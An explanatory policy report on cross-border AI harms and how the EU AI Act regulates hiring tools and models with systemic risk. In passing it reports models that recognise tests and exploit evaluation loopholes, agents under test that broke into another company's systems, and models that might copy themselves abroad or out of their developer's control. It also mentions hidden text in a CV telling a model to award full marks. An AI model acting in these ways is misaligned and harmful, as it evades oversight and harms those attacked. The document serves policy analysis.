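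It is unclear how much such operations achieve, and this is harder to establish than how far they reach. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-written content can influence people as effectively as content written by humans. But an experiment that changes what people say they believe doesn't show that a foreign campaign has changed how they vote, since the campaign first has to get their attention.

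The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organizations around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. The victims' governments could have required better defenses, but only the developer could have noticed what the accounts were doing and closed them. Most such attacks harm only their targets, who can often restore their systems and claim on insurance, but malware that copies itself can spread to people the attacker did not target.

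### Biological weapons and loss of control

Helping someone make a contagious pathogen is the clearest case of a cross-border harm on all five questions. The victims could be anywhere, the disease spreads by itself, nobody can reverse the deaths, and one country's failure could expose the rest. But not all chemical and biological weapons spread this way. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, and the damage stayed in Tokyo. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person either. If AI helped someone carry out a sarin or anthrax attack in their own country, the harm would largely stay there, though the help might come from a foreign model.

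*Loss of control* means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The damage could be small and local if the system stays on its developer's computers, but the system might instead copy itself to servers abroad or attack foreign targets over the internet, affecting countries that had no say in the developer's precautions. Some elements of this scenario already exist. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and in July OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems.

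According to Tran, experts and policymakers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how it would come about, and when. For biological weapons, the main disagreement is about how much good answers to laboratory questions help someone who must also obtain materials and do the physical work. For loss of control, people disagree about whether future systems will pursue aims their developers did not intend, and whether the developers would notice in time.

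The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. These are opinions from people who mostly do not study such risks, and AI has improved greatly since then. But the wide spread shows that specialists disagree among themselves as well as with the public.

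Governments may have to act before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is worse when models behave differently under testing, because a reassuring result is then weaker evidence of safety.

Sharing a risk across countries also changes how likely a disaster must be before a government has reason to prevent it. Suppose a disaster would cost the world 10,000, with a tenth of that falling on the country that could prevent it, and a safeguard costing 30 would remove the risk. The safeguard is worthwhile for the world if the probability of disaster exceeds 0.3%, but for that country alone only if it exceeds 3%. If the country accepts an estimate of 1%, it will sensibly decide not to act, although the world as a whole would gain from the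 safeguard.

### The nine harms in one table

The table shows the typical case of each harm. It lists ordinary privacy breaches separately from data scraping by foreign companies, which the next part covers.

| Harm | Victims | Who could prevent it | Spreads to new victims? | Can anyone reverse or compensate it? | Countries that must fail before everyone is at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
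| Hiring or credit discrimination | Deploying country | Deploying country | No | Mostly | All | Contained, may repeat |
| Faulty medical device | Deploying country | Deploying country | No | Compensation only | All | Contained, may repeat |
| Privacy breach by a firm active in the country | Deploying country | Deploying country | Rarely | Partly | All | Contained, may repeat |
| Faces scraped by a foreign firm | Many countries | Mainly the firm's home country | No | Partly, by deletion | One | Spilling, by remote action |
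| Chatbot's harm to a minor | Deploying country | Deploying country, if the firm values the market | No | Often only compensation | All | Contained, may repeat |
| Sexual deepfake | Usually the perpetrator's country | Deploying country, in part | No | Partly | All | Contained, unless the perpetrator is abroad |
| Manipulation of foreign voters | Target country | Country of the operators or developer, and the target in part | Rarely | Hardly | One for any single target | Spilling, by remote action |
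| Cyberattack from abroad | Target countries | Country of the attacker or developer, and the target in part | If the malware copies itself | Often | One | Spilling, by remote action or contagion |
| Help with a contagious weapon | Potentially everywhere | Country of the attacker or developer | Yes | No | One | Spilling, by contagion |
| Loss of control | Potentially everywhere | Country of the developer or operator | Possibly | Possibly not | One | Spilling in the severe cases |

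### Faces scraped from abroad

Clearview AI is an American company that collects pictures of faces from the public internet so that customers can upload a photograph and search for matches. The British privacy regulator, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting images of UK residents, according to the regulator's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely sided with the regulator in October 2025.

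The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge in October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three points at issue. The first is whether Clearview monitors the behavior of people in the UK, since the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers foreign companies that do. The second is whether, if it doesn't, the law still covers the company because its work relates to monitoring by its customers. The third is Clearview's argument that services to foreign governments, such as searches for their police, fall outside the law. The campaign group Privacy International replies that a private company can't claim the immunity of its state customers. *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (Crane, 2026) adds that the appeal also concerns the reach of the EU's GDPR, from which the British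 law derives.

Even a complete legal victory might not stop the harm. Clearview ignored European fines totalling about €100 million, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* attributes the problem to the difficulty of enforcing EU rulings against companies with no physical presence in the EU. A court can rule that a law applies to a foreign company, but collecting the fine requires the company to have assets, staff or customers within the court's reach. Italy had this power over OpenAI because OpenAI wanted Italian users. Clearview markets its tools mainly to law enforcement and can do without European customers.

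The Austrian privacy group noyb has therefore tried another route. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that noyb asked prosecutors to pursue the company and its executives, who could face jail. This puts pressure on executives who want to travel to Europe, even if the company has nothing to lose there. Until such pressure works, the people in the database depend on a government they didn't elect, and the harm crosses borders. The mixed benefits that Dennis and colleagues found for international action suggest that privacy rules can be a national matter, but they need help from abroad when the company can ignore them.

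### One flaw in thirty countries

Failures that many countries share are harder to classify. In the earlier example, vendors in thirty countries build hiring tools on one biased model. If each country's regulator has a 10% chance of missing the flaw, three will miss it on average. If their tests are independent, the chance that nine or more miss it is about 0.2%, and the chance that all thirty do is practically zero. If they all rely on the same faulty test, the average is still three, but there is a 10% chance that all thirty miss it.

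The thirty harms from biased hiring add up but stay within their own countries. Sharing a test creates a separate danger, so regulators that cooperate should probably exchange results from several different tests instead of all adopting one.

The classification changes from repetition to contagion if failures in some countries make matters worse in others. Suppose banks in thirty countries use the same trading model, and it leads them all to sell at once. Falling prices then hurt banks that never used the model, and people in countries that had banned it could lose their savings. Tran includes errors in algorithmic trading among the failures that could spread worldwide in this way. The trading model and the hiring model may have the same number of users in the same countries, so a regulator cannot tell which kind of harm to expect by counting the countries where a product is sold.

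### What victims abroad can recover

Tran is mainly concerned with what happens after the damage. The smallest example is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of taking part in bribery that he had reported. The damage did not spread to other people and OpenAI could correct it, so the case is closer to a contained harm than to one that spills over. Tran points out that even this narrow complaint raised the questions of who is responsible for a chatbot's statements and which courts should decide.

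For larger harms, Tran looks at how governments arranged compensation in other fields. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, the reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault, and victims bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. Private insurance covers at least €700 million, the national government at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. During the Covid-19 pandemic, international schemes also paid people injured by vaccines without making them prove that the manufacturer was at fault.

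Tran acknowledges that this is difficult to apply to AI. A reactor has one obvious operator, while a faulty chatbot may involve a model developer, a firm that adapted the model and a business that used it. Making that business pay could ruin a start-up in a poor country for a flaw that a rich foreign company introduced. If public money were used instead, taxpayers would cover the losses and the companies would keep the profits.

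The sums also limit which harms such a scheme could cover. The three nuclear layers add up to €1.5 billion, enough to compensate many people for faulty devices or unfair loan decisions. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $12.5 trillion by the end of 2024, several thousand times as much. Compensation can back up prevention for contained harms and limited attacks, but almost all the effort against a pandemic has to go into preventing it.

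### The objection that no harm is local

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, disputes the assumption behind any sorting of this kind. Paz argues that regulators treat risk as a property of a particular system and harm as a fairly local result, when harm emerges from interactions among software, companies, users and the rules themselves. Because companies adapt to rules, a rule may move harm somewhere less visible while everyone appears to comply.

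Paz's example is a law against discrimination in hiring and credit that puts strict duties on high-risk systems. Firms respond by splitting one system into a filter, a recommendation tool, and a human reviewer. Each part falls below the legal threshold and auditors find nothing wrong with any of them, but together they discriminate. Smaller firms leave the market because they can't afford the paperwork. Paz gives no measurements, so the scenario illustrates how this can happen but not how often it does.

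A numerical example shows the mechanism. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long been suspicious when one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Suppose three screening stages each pass 50% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants. The ratio at each stage is 92%, which passes the test. After all three stages, 12.5% of white applicants and 9.7% of Black applicants remain, a ratio of 78%, which fails it.

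Yet the employer, the applicants and the regulator in this example can all be in one country, even though the harm is hard to trace to a particular stage of the hiring process. The national regulator can audit the final selection instead of each component, without a foreign government's help. Paz also warns that firms may move functions to another jurisdiction, but an employer that sends its screening abroad remains within its own regulator's reach.

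Tran makes a stronger geographical claim, that cross-border harm is built into the way companies develop AI. Errors in a widely used model pass into products all over the world, and weak regulation in one country can let through failures that affect others. Much of this harm is the same defect repeated in different countries. Even though the defect comes from a single foreign source, a government that can detect it, alone or with other regulators' test results, can still keep the product out.

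The objection is harder to answer for slow and diffuse harms. Tran's examples include reliable information gradually eroding across the world and biases slowly altering social and cultural norms. Errors in AI output from one country can also enter the training data of models in another. No one can say where such damage first occurred, or which government's rules would have prevented it, so the five questions don't lead to a clear answer. Tran compares these harms to environmental decline, where each government can leave the expense to others or decide that the damage is too gradual to need attention yet.

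## Regulating contained harms as product safety: the EU's high-risk rules

The EU regulates hiring software much as it regulates lifts and toys. The manufacturer tests the product, documents that it meets the EU's requirements and puts a CE mark on it, and national inspectors can order it off the market if it proves unsafe. The AI Act extends this method to high-risk AI systems, including some that are not part of a physical product.

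Suppose an American company builds a tool that scores applicants' CVs, using another company's general-purpose model, and sells it to a Portuguese supermarket chain, which interviews the applicants with the highest scores. The Act binds the American vendor because it sells the tool in the EU. Most of the duties on the vendor and the supermarket start on 2 December 2027.

### How the tool becomes high-risk

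An AI system can be high-risk in two ways, according to *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. One is through products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices and lifts. AI is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Software that guides a surgeon's instruments would usually qualify.

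The other way is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and policing. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the CV tool is on the list.

The list classifies systems by *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. An employer can change that purpose. If the supermarket's staff pasted CVs into a general chatbot and asked it to rank them, the chain could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), would then require the chatbot's maker to give the chain technical documentation, explain known weaknesses and provide access for testing, unless the maker has clearly ruled out high-risk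 uses.

Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, for instance when they don't materially influence a decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare for an assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify.

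The CV tool could not, because the exception never covers *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their likely performance at work. Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't exempt the tool either. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on classification, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads to mean that human involvement alone does not take a system out of Annex III. Angene (2026) draws the same lesson for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The guidance was due by 2 February 2026, and according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year.

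A vendor decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must record its reasoning, show it to national authorities if they ask, and enter the system in a public EU database. The database entry still shows which of the four conditions the vendor relies on, but the Omnibus removed the summary of the vendor's reasons and the list of member states where the system is on sale.

### What the vendor has to build in

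Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Article | Requirement | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Set a limit on differences in scores between groups, and test against it |
| 10, data | Use relevant and representative data, and check it for bias | Make sure a tool trained on American CVs can read Portuguese ones fairly |
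| 11, documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance | Describe the data, the design and the test results |
| 12, records | Log events automatically | Let an inspector trace how one applicant got a low score |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers clear instructions | Warn that the tool is less accurate for people with career breaks |
| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, overrule and stop the system | Let a recruiter interview someone with a low score |
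| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist tampering | Ignore hidden text in a CV that tells the model to award full marks |

These duties protect applicants, who have no contract with the vendor and may not know its name. National authorities enforce the duties. But the requirements are mostly about process, and the Act has no equivalent of the American 80% rule of thumb for selection rates, so the vendor picks its own threshold and has to justify it.

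Article 10 also requires data that suits the place where people will use the system. This is unusual for a rule that applies to foreign developers, because an American company selling a system for use in Portugal must adapt its tests to Portuguese schools and surnames.

Measuring ethnic bias requires knowing or estimating the applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts. The Omnibus therefore widened an exemption for vendors of high-risk systems to cover deployers too. Both may process data on ethnicity if it is strictly necessary for finding bias and if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must secure the data, keep it from third parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The supermarket could now test the tool on its own applicants, though the exemption doesn't require it to.

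In Paz's hiring scenario, firms avoid regulation by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. Under the Act, every part that scores applicants would still be high-risk, because scoring is profiling. But each vendor would test only its own part, so the supermarket's voluntary test might be the only one to detect discrimination caused by the parts working together.

### Who checks the tool before an employer uses it

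Before it sells the tool, the vendor has to do a *conformity assessment* to show that the system meets Articles 9 to 15. Vendors of hiring software do this themselves. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, may need an outside assessor. AI in medical devices and other Annex I products generally follows the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves an independent body. After assessing the CV tool, the vendor signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in the EU database.

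So the tool can reach thousands of applicants before any public official or independent laboratory has examined it. But several companies in the supply chain must check the paperwork. A vendor outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. An importer must check that the vendor has appointed one, done the assessment and drawn up the documents, and must not sell the tool if it has reason to think the tool breaks the rules. A distributor must check for the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions.

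These companies are unlikely to discover that a model is biased. They help applicants mainly because national authorities can order them to stop selling the tool. Clearview AI's unpaid European fines show how little an authority can do when it has no such company within reach. Cloud software can weaken this chain. If the supermarket subscribes directly through the American vendor's website, there may be no importer or distributor, only the vendor's representative and the supermarket itself.

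### What the employer owes applicants

The supermarket, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and give a trained person the authority to oversee the tool. It must keep the tool's logs for at least six months and stop using the tool if it appears dangerous. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The Portuguese market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, would normally enforce the employer's duties.

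Employers need duties of their own because they can create bias that no vendor would find. If the chain sets the tool to reject everyone with a career gap of more than six months, it will turn away many mothers, even if the vendor's model is fair. American judges in the Workday case have had to make the same distinction between what the software does by itself and the settings that employers choose.

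Some deployers must also carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a system. They must describe who the system will affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if someone is harmed, then send the assessment to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A state-run hospital in Lisbon would therefore need an assessment to use the CV tool, while the supermarket would not, even though a wrongly rejected applicant would be no better off at the supermarket.

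The Omnibus lightened this duty too. Deployers can now refer to the privacy assessment they have already done under data protection law, and the AI Office must provide a questionnaire for them to fill in.

### What happens when the tool discriminates

Suppose the supermarket interviews 20% of applicants born in Portugal but only 12% of equally qualified applicants born in Brazil, because the tool undervalues Brazilian diplomas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a *serious incident*, which includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the scores amount to unlawful ethnic discrimination, the supermarket has to tell the vendor and the authority. The vendor must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it to the authority in the country where it happened, here Portugal.

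The Portuguese authority can also act on complaints from anyone who thinks the Act has been broken. It can demand the vendor's test results, order a correction and take the tool off the market. Under the amended law, a national equality body can get the tool's documentation through the authority, so two regulators with different expertise can work on the same case.

If the problem reaches beyond Portugal, the authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. If the vendor does nothing, Portugal can provisionally ban the tool. If neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other states must also take suitable measures. One regulator's discovery can therefore protect applicants in all 27 states from a flawed product that could repeat the same harm in many of them.

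The AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises some hiring tools. It has exclusive power over a tool's provider when that company, or another in its group, also made the general-purpose model the tool runs on. It also has exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms, which include LinkedIn. If OpenAI sold a CV tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while the Portuguese authority would still supervise the supermarket.

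Incident reports in such cases go to the AI Office, which forwards them to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the representative were in Dublin, Ireland would receive the report, even if every rejected applicant was in Portugal. Portugal could ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office would have four months to say whether it will. This lets specialists in general-purpose models supervise products built on those models, but it moves the decision away from the country where the harm occurs.

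Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to smaller ones, so the maximum would be €60 million for a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion and €300,000 for a small vendor with a turnover of €10 million. Applicants rejected by a hiring tool receive none of this money. Fines from the AI Office go into the EU's budget, and applicants who want compensation have to sue under anti-discrimination law.

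### Why product rules suit a harm that stays in one country

Portugal has nearly everything it needs to deal with the biased CV tool. The applicants, the employer and the hiring records are all there, so an inspector can compare who applied with who got interviews. The tool also harms Portuguese voters, which gives their government a reason to pay for inspectors.

Most importantly, a country can prevent these harms at home by keeping the product out. Once Portuguese employers stop using a hiring tool, it can no longer reject their applicants, even if employers in Texas still use it. Banning an AI model that could help someone make a contagious pathogen doesn't give a country the same protection, because a pathogen made abroad could still spread there.

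Self-assessment by vendors is also easier to accept because the harm builds up gradually. Biased software rejects applicants one at a time, so regulators who miss the problem at first can still prevent most of the damage after the first complaints, and a court can order compensation for the people already rejected. An inspection that starts after the product is on sale would come too late for a harm that could kill thousands of people before anyone noticed.

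Portugal has only limited power to refuse the product on its own, however. The Act sets common rules so that companies can sell the same system throughout the EU, and a member state generally can't ban a compliant tool just because it wants stricter rules. In the earlier example of two countries that want rules of 8 and 2, the stricter one gives up some of what it wants, but vendors avoid up to 27 separate assessments.

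Article 2(11) restores some of that freedom by letting member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. It is less clear whether the clause covers job applicants, who don't yet work for the employer. If it doesn't, Portugal could regulate software that monitors supermarket staff more strictly than software that decides whom to hire.

### Why the rules are late

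The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June, the Council approved it on 29 June, and their presidents signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date, but Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), confirms the June vote.

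The change delayed the start by 16 months for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. It came so late that *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (The Brussels Times, 2026) still told employers on 28 August that the hiring rules had begun that month.

According to the Omnibus, the main reasons for the delay were that member states were slow to set up their authorities and the technical standards were not ready. A *harmonised standard* is a detailed specification that the EU has formally recognized, and a product that follows it counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025.

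By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was available. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as covering quality management, or how a provider organizes its work. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations. Standards for matters such as data and accuracy were still in development, so the vendor of the CV tool would have to work out its own way to test for bias and persuade a regulator that the method was good enough.

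Technical committees are thus deciding questions that affect people's rights, such as how much testing for discrimination is enough. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

For some tools the wait could be much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor sells the first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Public authorities have a deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use, but private employers have no such deadline.

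Vendors update most software often, so many tools will probably lose this exemption before long. But the exemption also gives vendors a reason not to update their tools. If a new model that removed the bias against Brazilian diplomas counted as a significant change, the vendor would have to meet every requirement.

### What compliance costs, and whether it is worth it

In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost a deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a more recent Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The two estimates may not cover the same costs, but even the low end of the newer one is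 well above the 2021 maximum of €14,500 for a provider.

Most of this is a fixed cost. At €40,400, a vendor with 500 customers pays about €81 per customer, while a start-up with two customers pays €20,200. If all 27 member states required their own assessment at that price, the vendor would pay about €1.1 million. A common EU procedure therefore saves money for companies that sell across Europe, but raises costs for a small firm that sells only at home and would otherwise have faced no rules.

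In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the EU overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has postponed rules that it should have rewritten, and companies will face much the same demands in December 2027. The Omnibus did make some real concessions, including simpler paperwork for small companies and a narrower definition of safety components, but it left the core of Articles 9 to 15 in place for hiring tools.

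Trade unionists make the opposite complaint, that simplification leaves people unprotected. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognize a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The Omnibus took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. In the meantime manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

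The new machinery safeguards must apply by the same date as the rules for other Annex I products, so the workers should face little delay in protection. But their protection now depends on the Commission meeting its deadline, and it missed its deadline for guidance on classification.

Job applicants still have rights during the postponement, because EU law has banned ethnic discrimination in recruitment since 2000. But until the rules start, they lack evidence. Someone who doesn't know that software scored their CV has little reason to complain, and an employer that kept no logs may be unable to explain the score. The duties to inform applicants and keep records would help applicants use these rights.

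How much the delay harms applicants depends on how well the rules would have worked. Suppose the CV tool handles 60,000 applications a year and bias wrongly turns away 1% of applicants. Over the 16-month delay, that is 800 people. If compliance would have prevented half of those rejections, the higher cost estimate comes to €101 for each person protected, which is cheap. If it would have prevented one in a hundred, the cost is €5,050 each, and the money might do more good spent on inspectors. Nobody has good evidence yet about which case is closer to the truth, because the rules have never applied to a hiring tool.

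## Regulating the most capable models: the EU's systemic-risk rules

Unlike the rules for hiring tools, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. These rules bind the company that makes a model, regardless of how its customers use it. Makers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties.

Suppose an American company is about to train its first very large language model and plans to launch it in the EU on 1 June 2027. The company will run the model in its own chatbot and sell access to other firms, including the vendor of the CV tool.

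### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines *systemic risk* by three conditions, none of which mentions national borders. The risk must be specific to the *high-impact capabilities* of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

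Talking a novice through the hardest steps of growing a virus could be a systemic risk in this sense, if only the best models can do it. Writing spam is not, because much weaker models already write it well enough.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The threshold rises as those models improve, so a model that met it in 2025 may no longer meet it in 2027, even though it can still give a novice the same help.

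Because capabilities are hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). The count includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data.

Developers often estimate the main part of this figure by multiplying the number of parameters in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. If the company's model has 500 billion parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. With 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training would pass the threshold on the sixth day and finish after 52 days.

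The company can do this calculation before training begins, so Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. When it does so, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because training went badly and the model performs no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

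The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into that class. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has overlooked. A company that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

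### What the law requires of the company

Some duties apply to every general-purpose model. The threshold for these duties is 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. The vendor of the CV tool would rely on the information from the model's provider to prepare its own paperwork. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

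Article 55 adds four duties for companies that provide models with systemic risk. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack.

The Act doesn't explain how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and signing it is voluntary. Its Safety and Security chapter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models with systemic risk. If the American company signs and takes the longest time the rules allow at each step, its calendar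 looks like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company learns that its planned training run will pass 10^25 operations |
| 18 January | It notifies the Commission |
| 15 February | It finishes its Safety and Security Framework, at most four weeks after the notification |
| 22 February | It sends the Framework to the AI Office, within five business days |
| 1 June | It launches the model and delivers its Model Report |
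| 22 June | It delivers the full report, if the AI Office let it launch with an interim one |
| 1 December | It updates the report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable |

### How the Code of Practice works

The *Framework* is a standing document that explains how the company will assess and reduce the systemic risks of its models. It must state when the company will run quick tests during training, what risk levels it uses, what safeguards each level requires, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It also names the people responsible.

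The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. The Code always requires it to assess four *specified systemic risks*:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk* is the danger that the model enables attacks or accidents with such materials, for example by making a weapon much easier to build or much more harmful.
- *Loss of control* is the danger that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
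- *Cyber offence* is the danger that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- *Harmful manipulation* is the danger that the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting.

The company must also consider whether the model poses any other systemic risk. The Code's examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and sexual images of children.

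For each risk, the company writes scenarios and tests how much the model would help bring them about. For biological risks, it might run an *uplift study*, which compares how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model. The tests must try to draw out the model's full capabilities, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to answer them. If the company doesn't involve outside evaluators, it must explain why.

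Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must have defined measurable levels based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Suppose its biological limit is an improvement of 30 percentage points in novices' success on a harmless stand-in task, and the study finds an improvement of 25. The Code requires a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the chance that testers missed some of the model's abilities. With a margin of 10 points, the company has to treat the result as 35, which is over the limit, so it can't launch until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

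Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, and giving access first to vetted users. The company must also protect the model from theft. At a minimum, it must plan for outside attackers without government backing, which the Code describes as about ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. It must also plan for insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out. The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than one already available for download, and it ends when a company makes its own model downloadable, because thieves would then gain nothing.

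The company presents the results to the AI Office in a *Model Report*. It must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that the Office can read what the model wrote.

After the launch, the company must keep monitoring how people use the model and report serious incidents. The deadline for a first report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement, is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. A final report, including the root cause, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The July 2026 break-in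 by OpenAI's agents falls under the five-day deadline.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

If the Office doubts the American company's figure of 25 points and talks don't resolve the matter, it can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these don't settle it, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. Under it, the Office can request as much access as the company's employees have, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces).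 The Office can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see which questions the evaluators asked.

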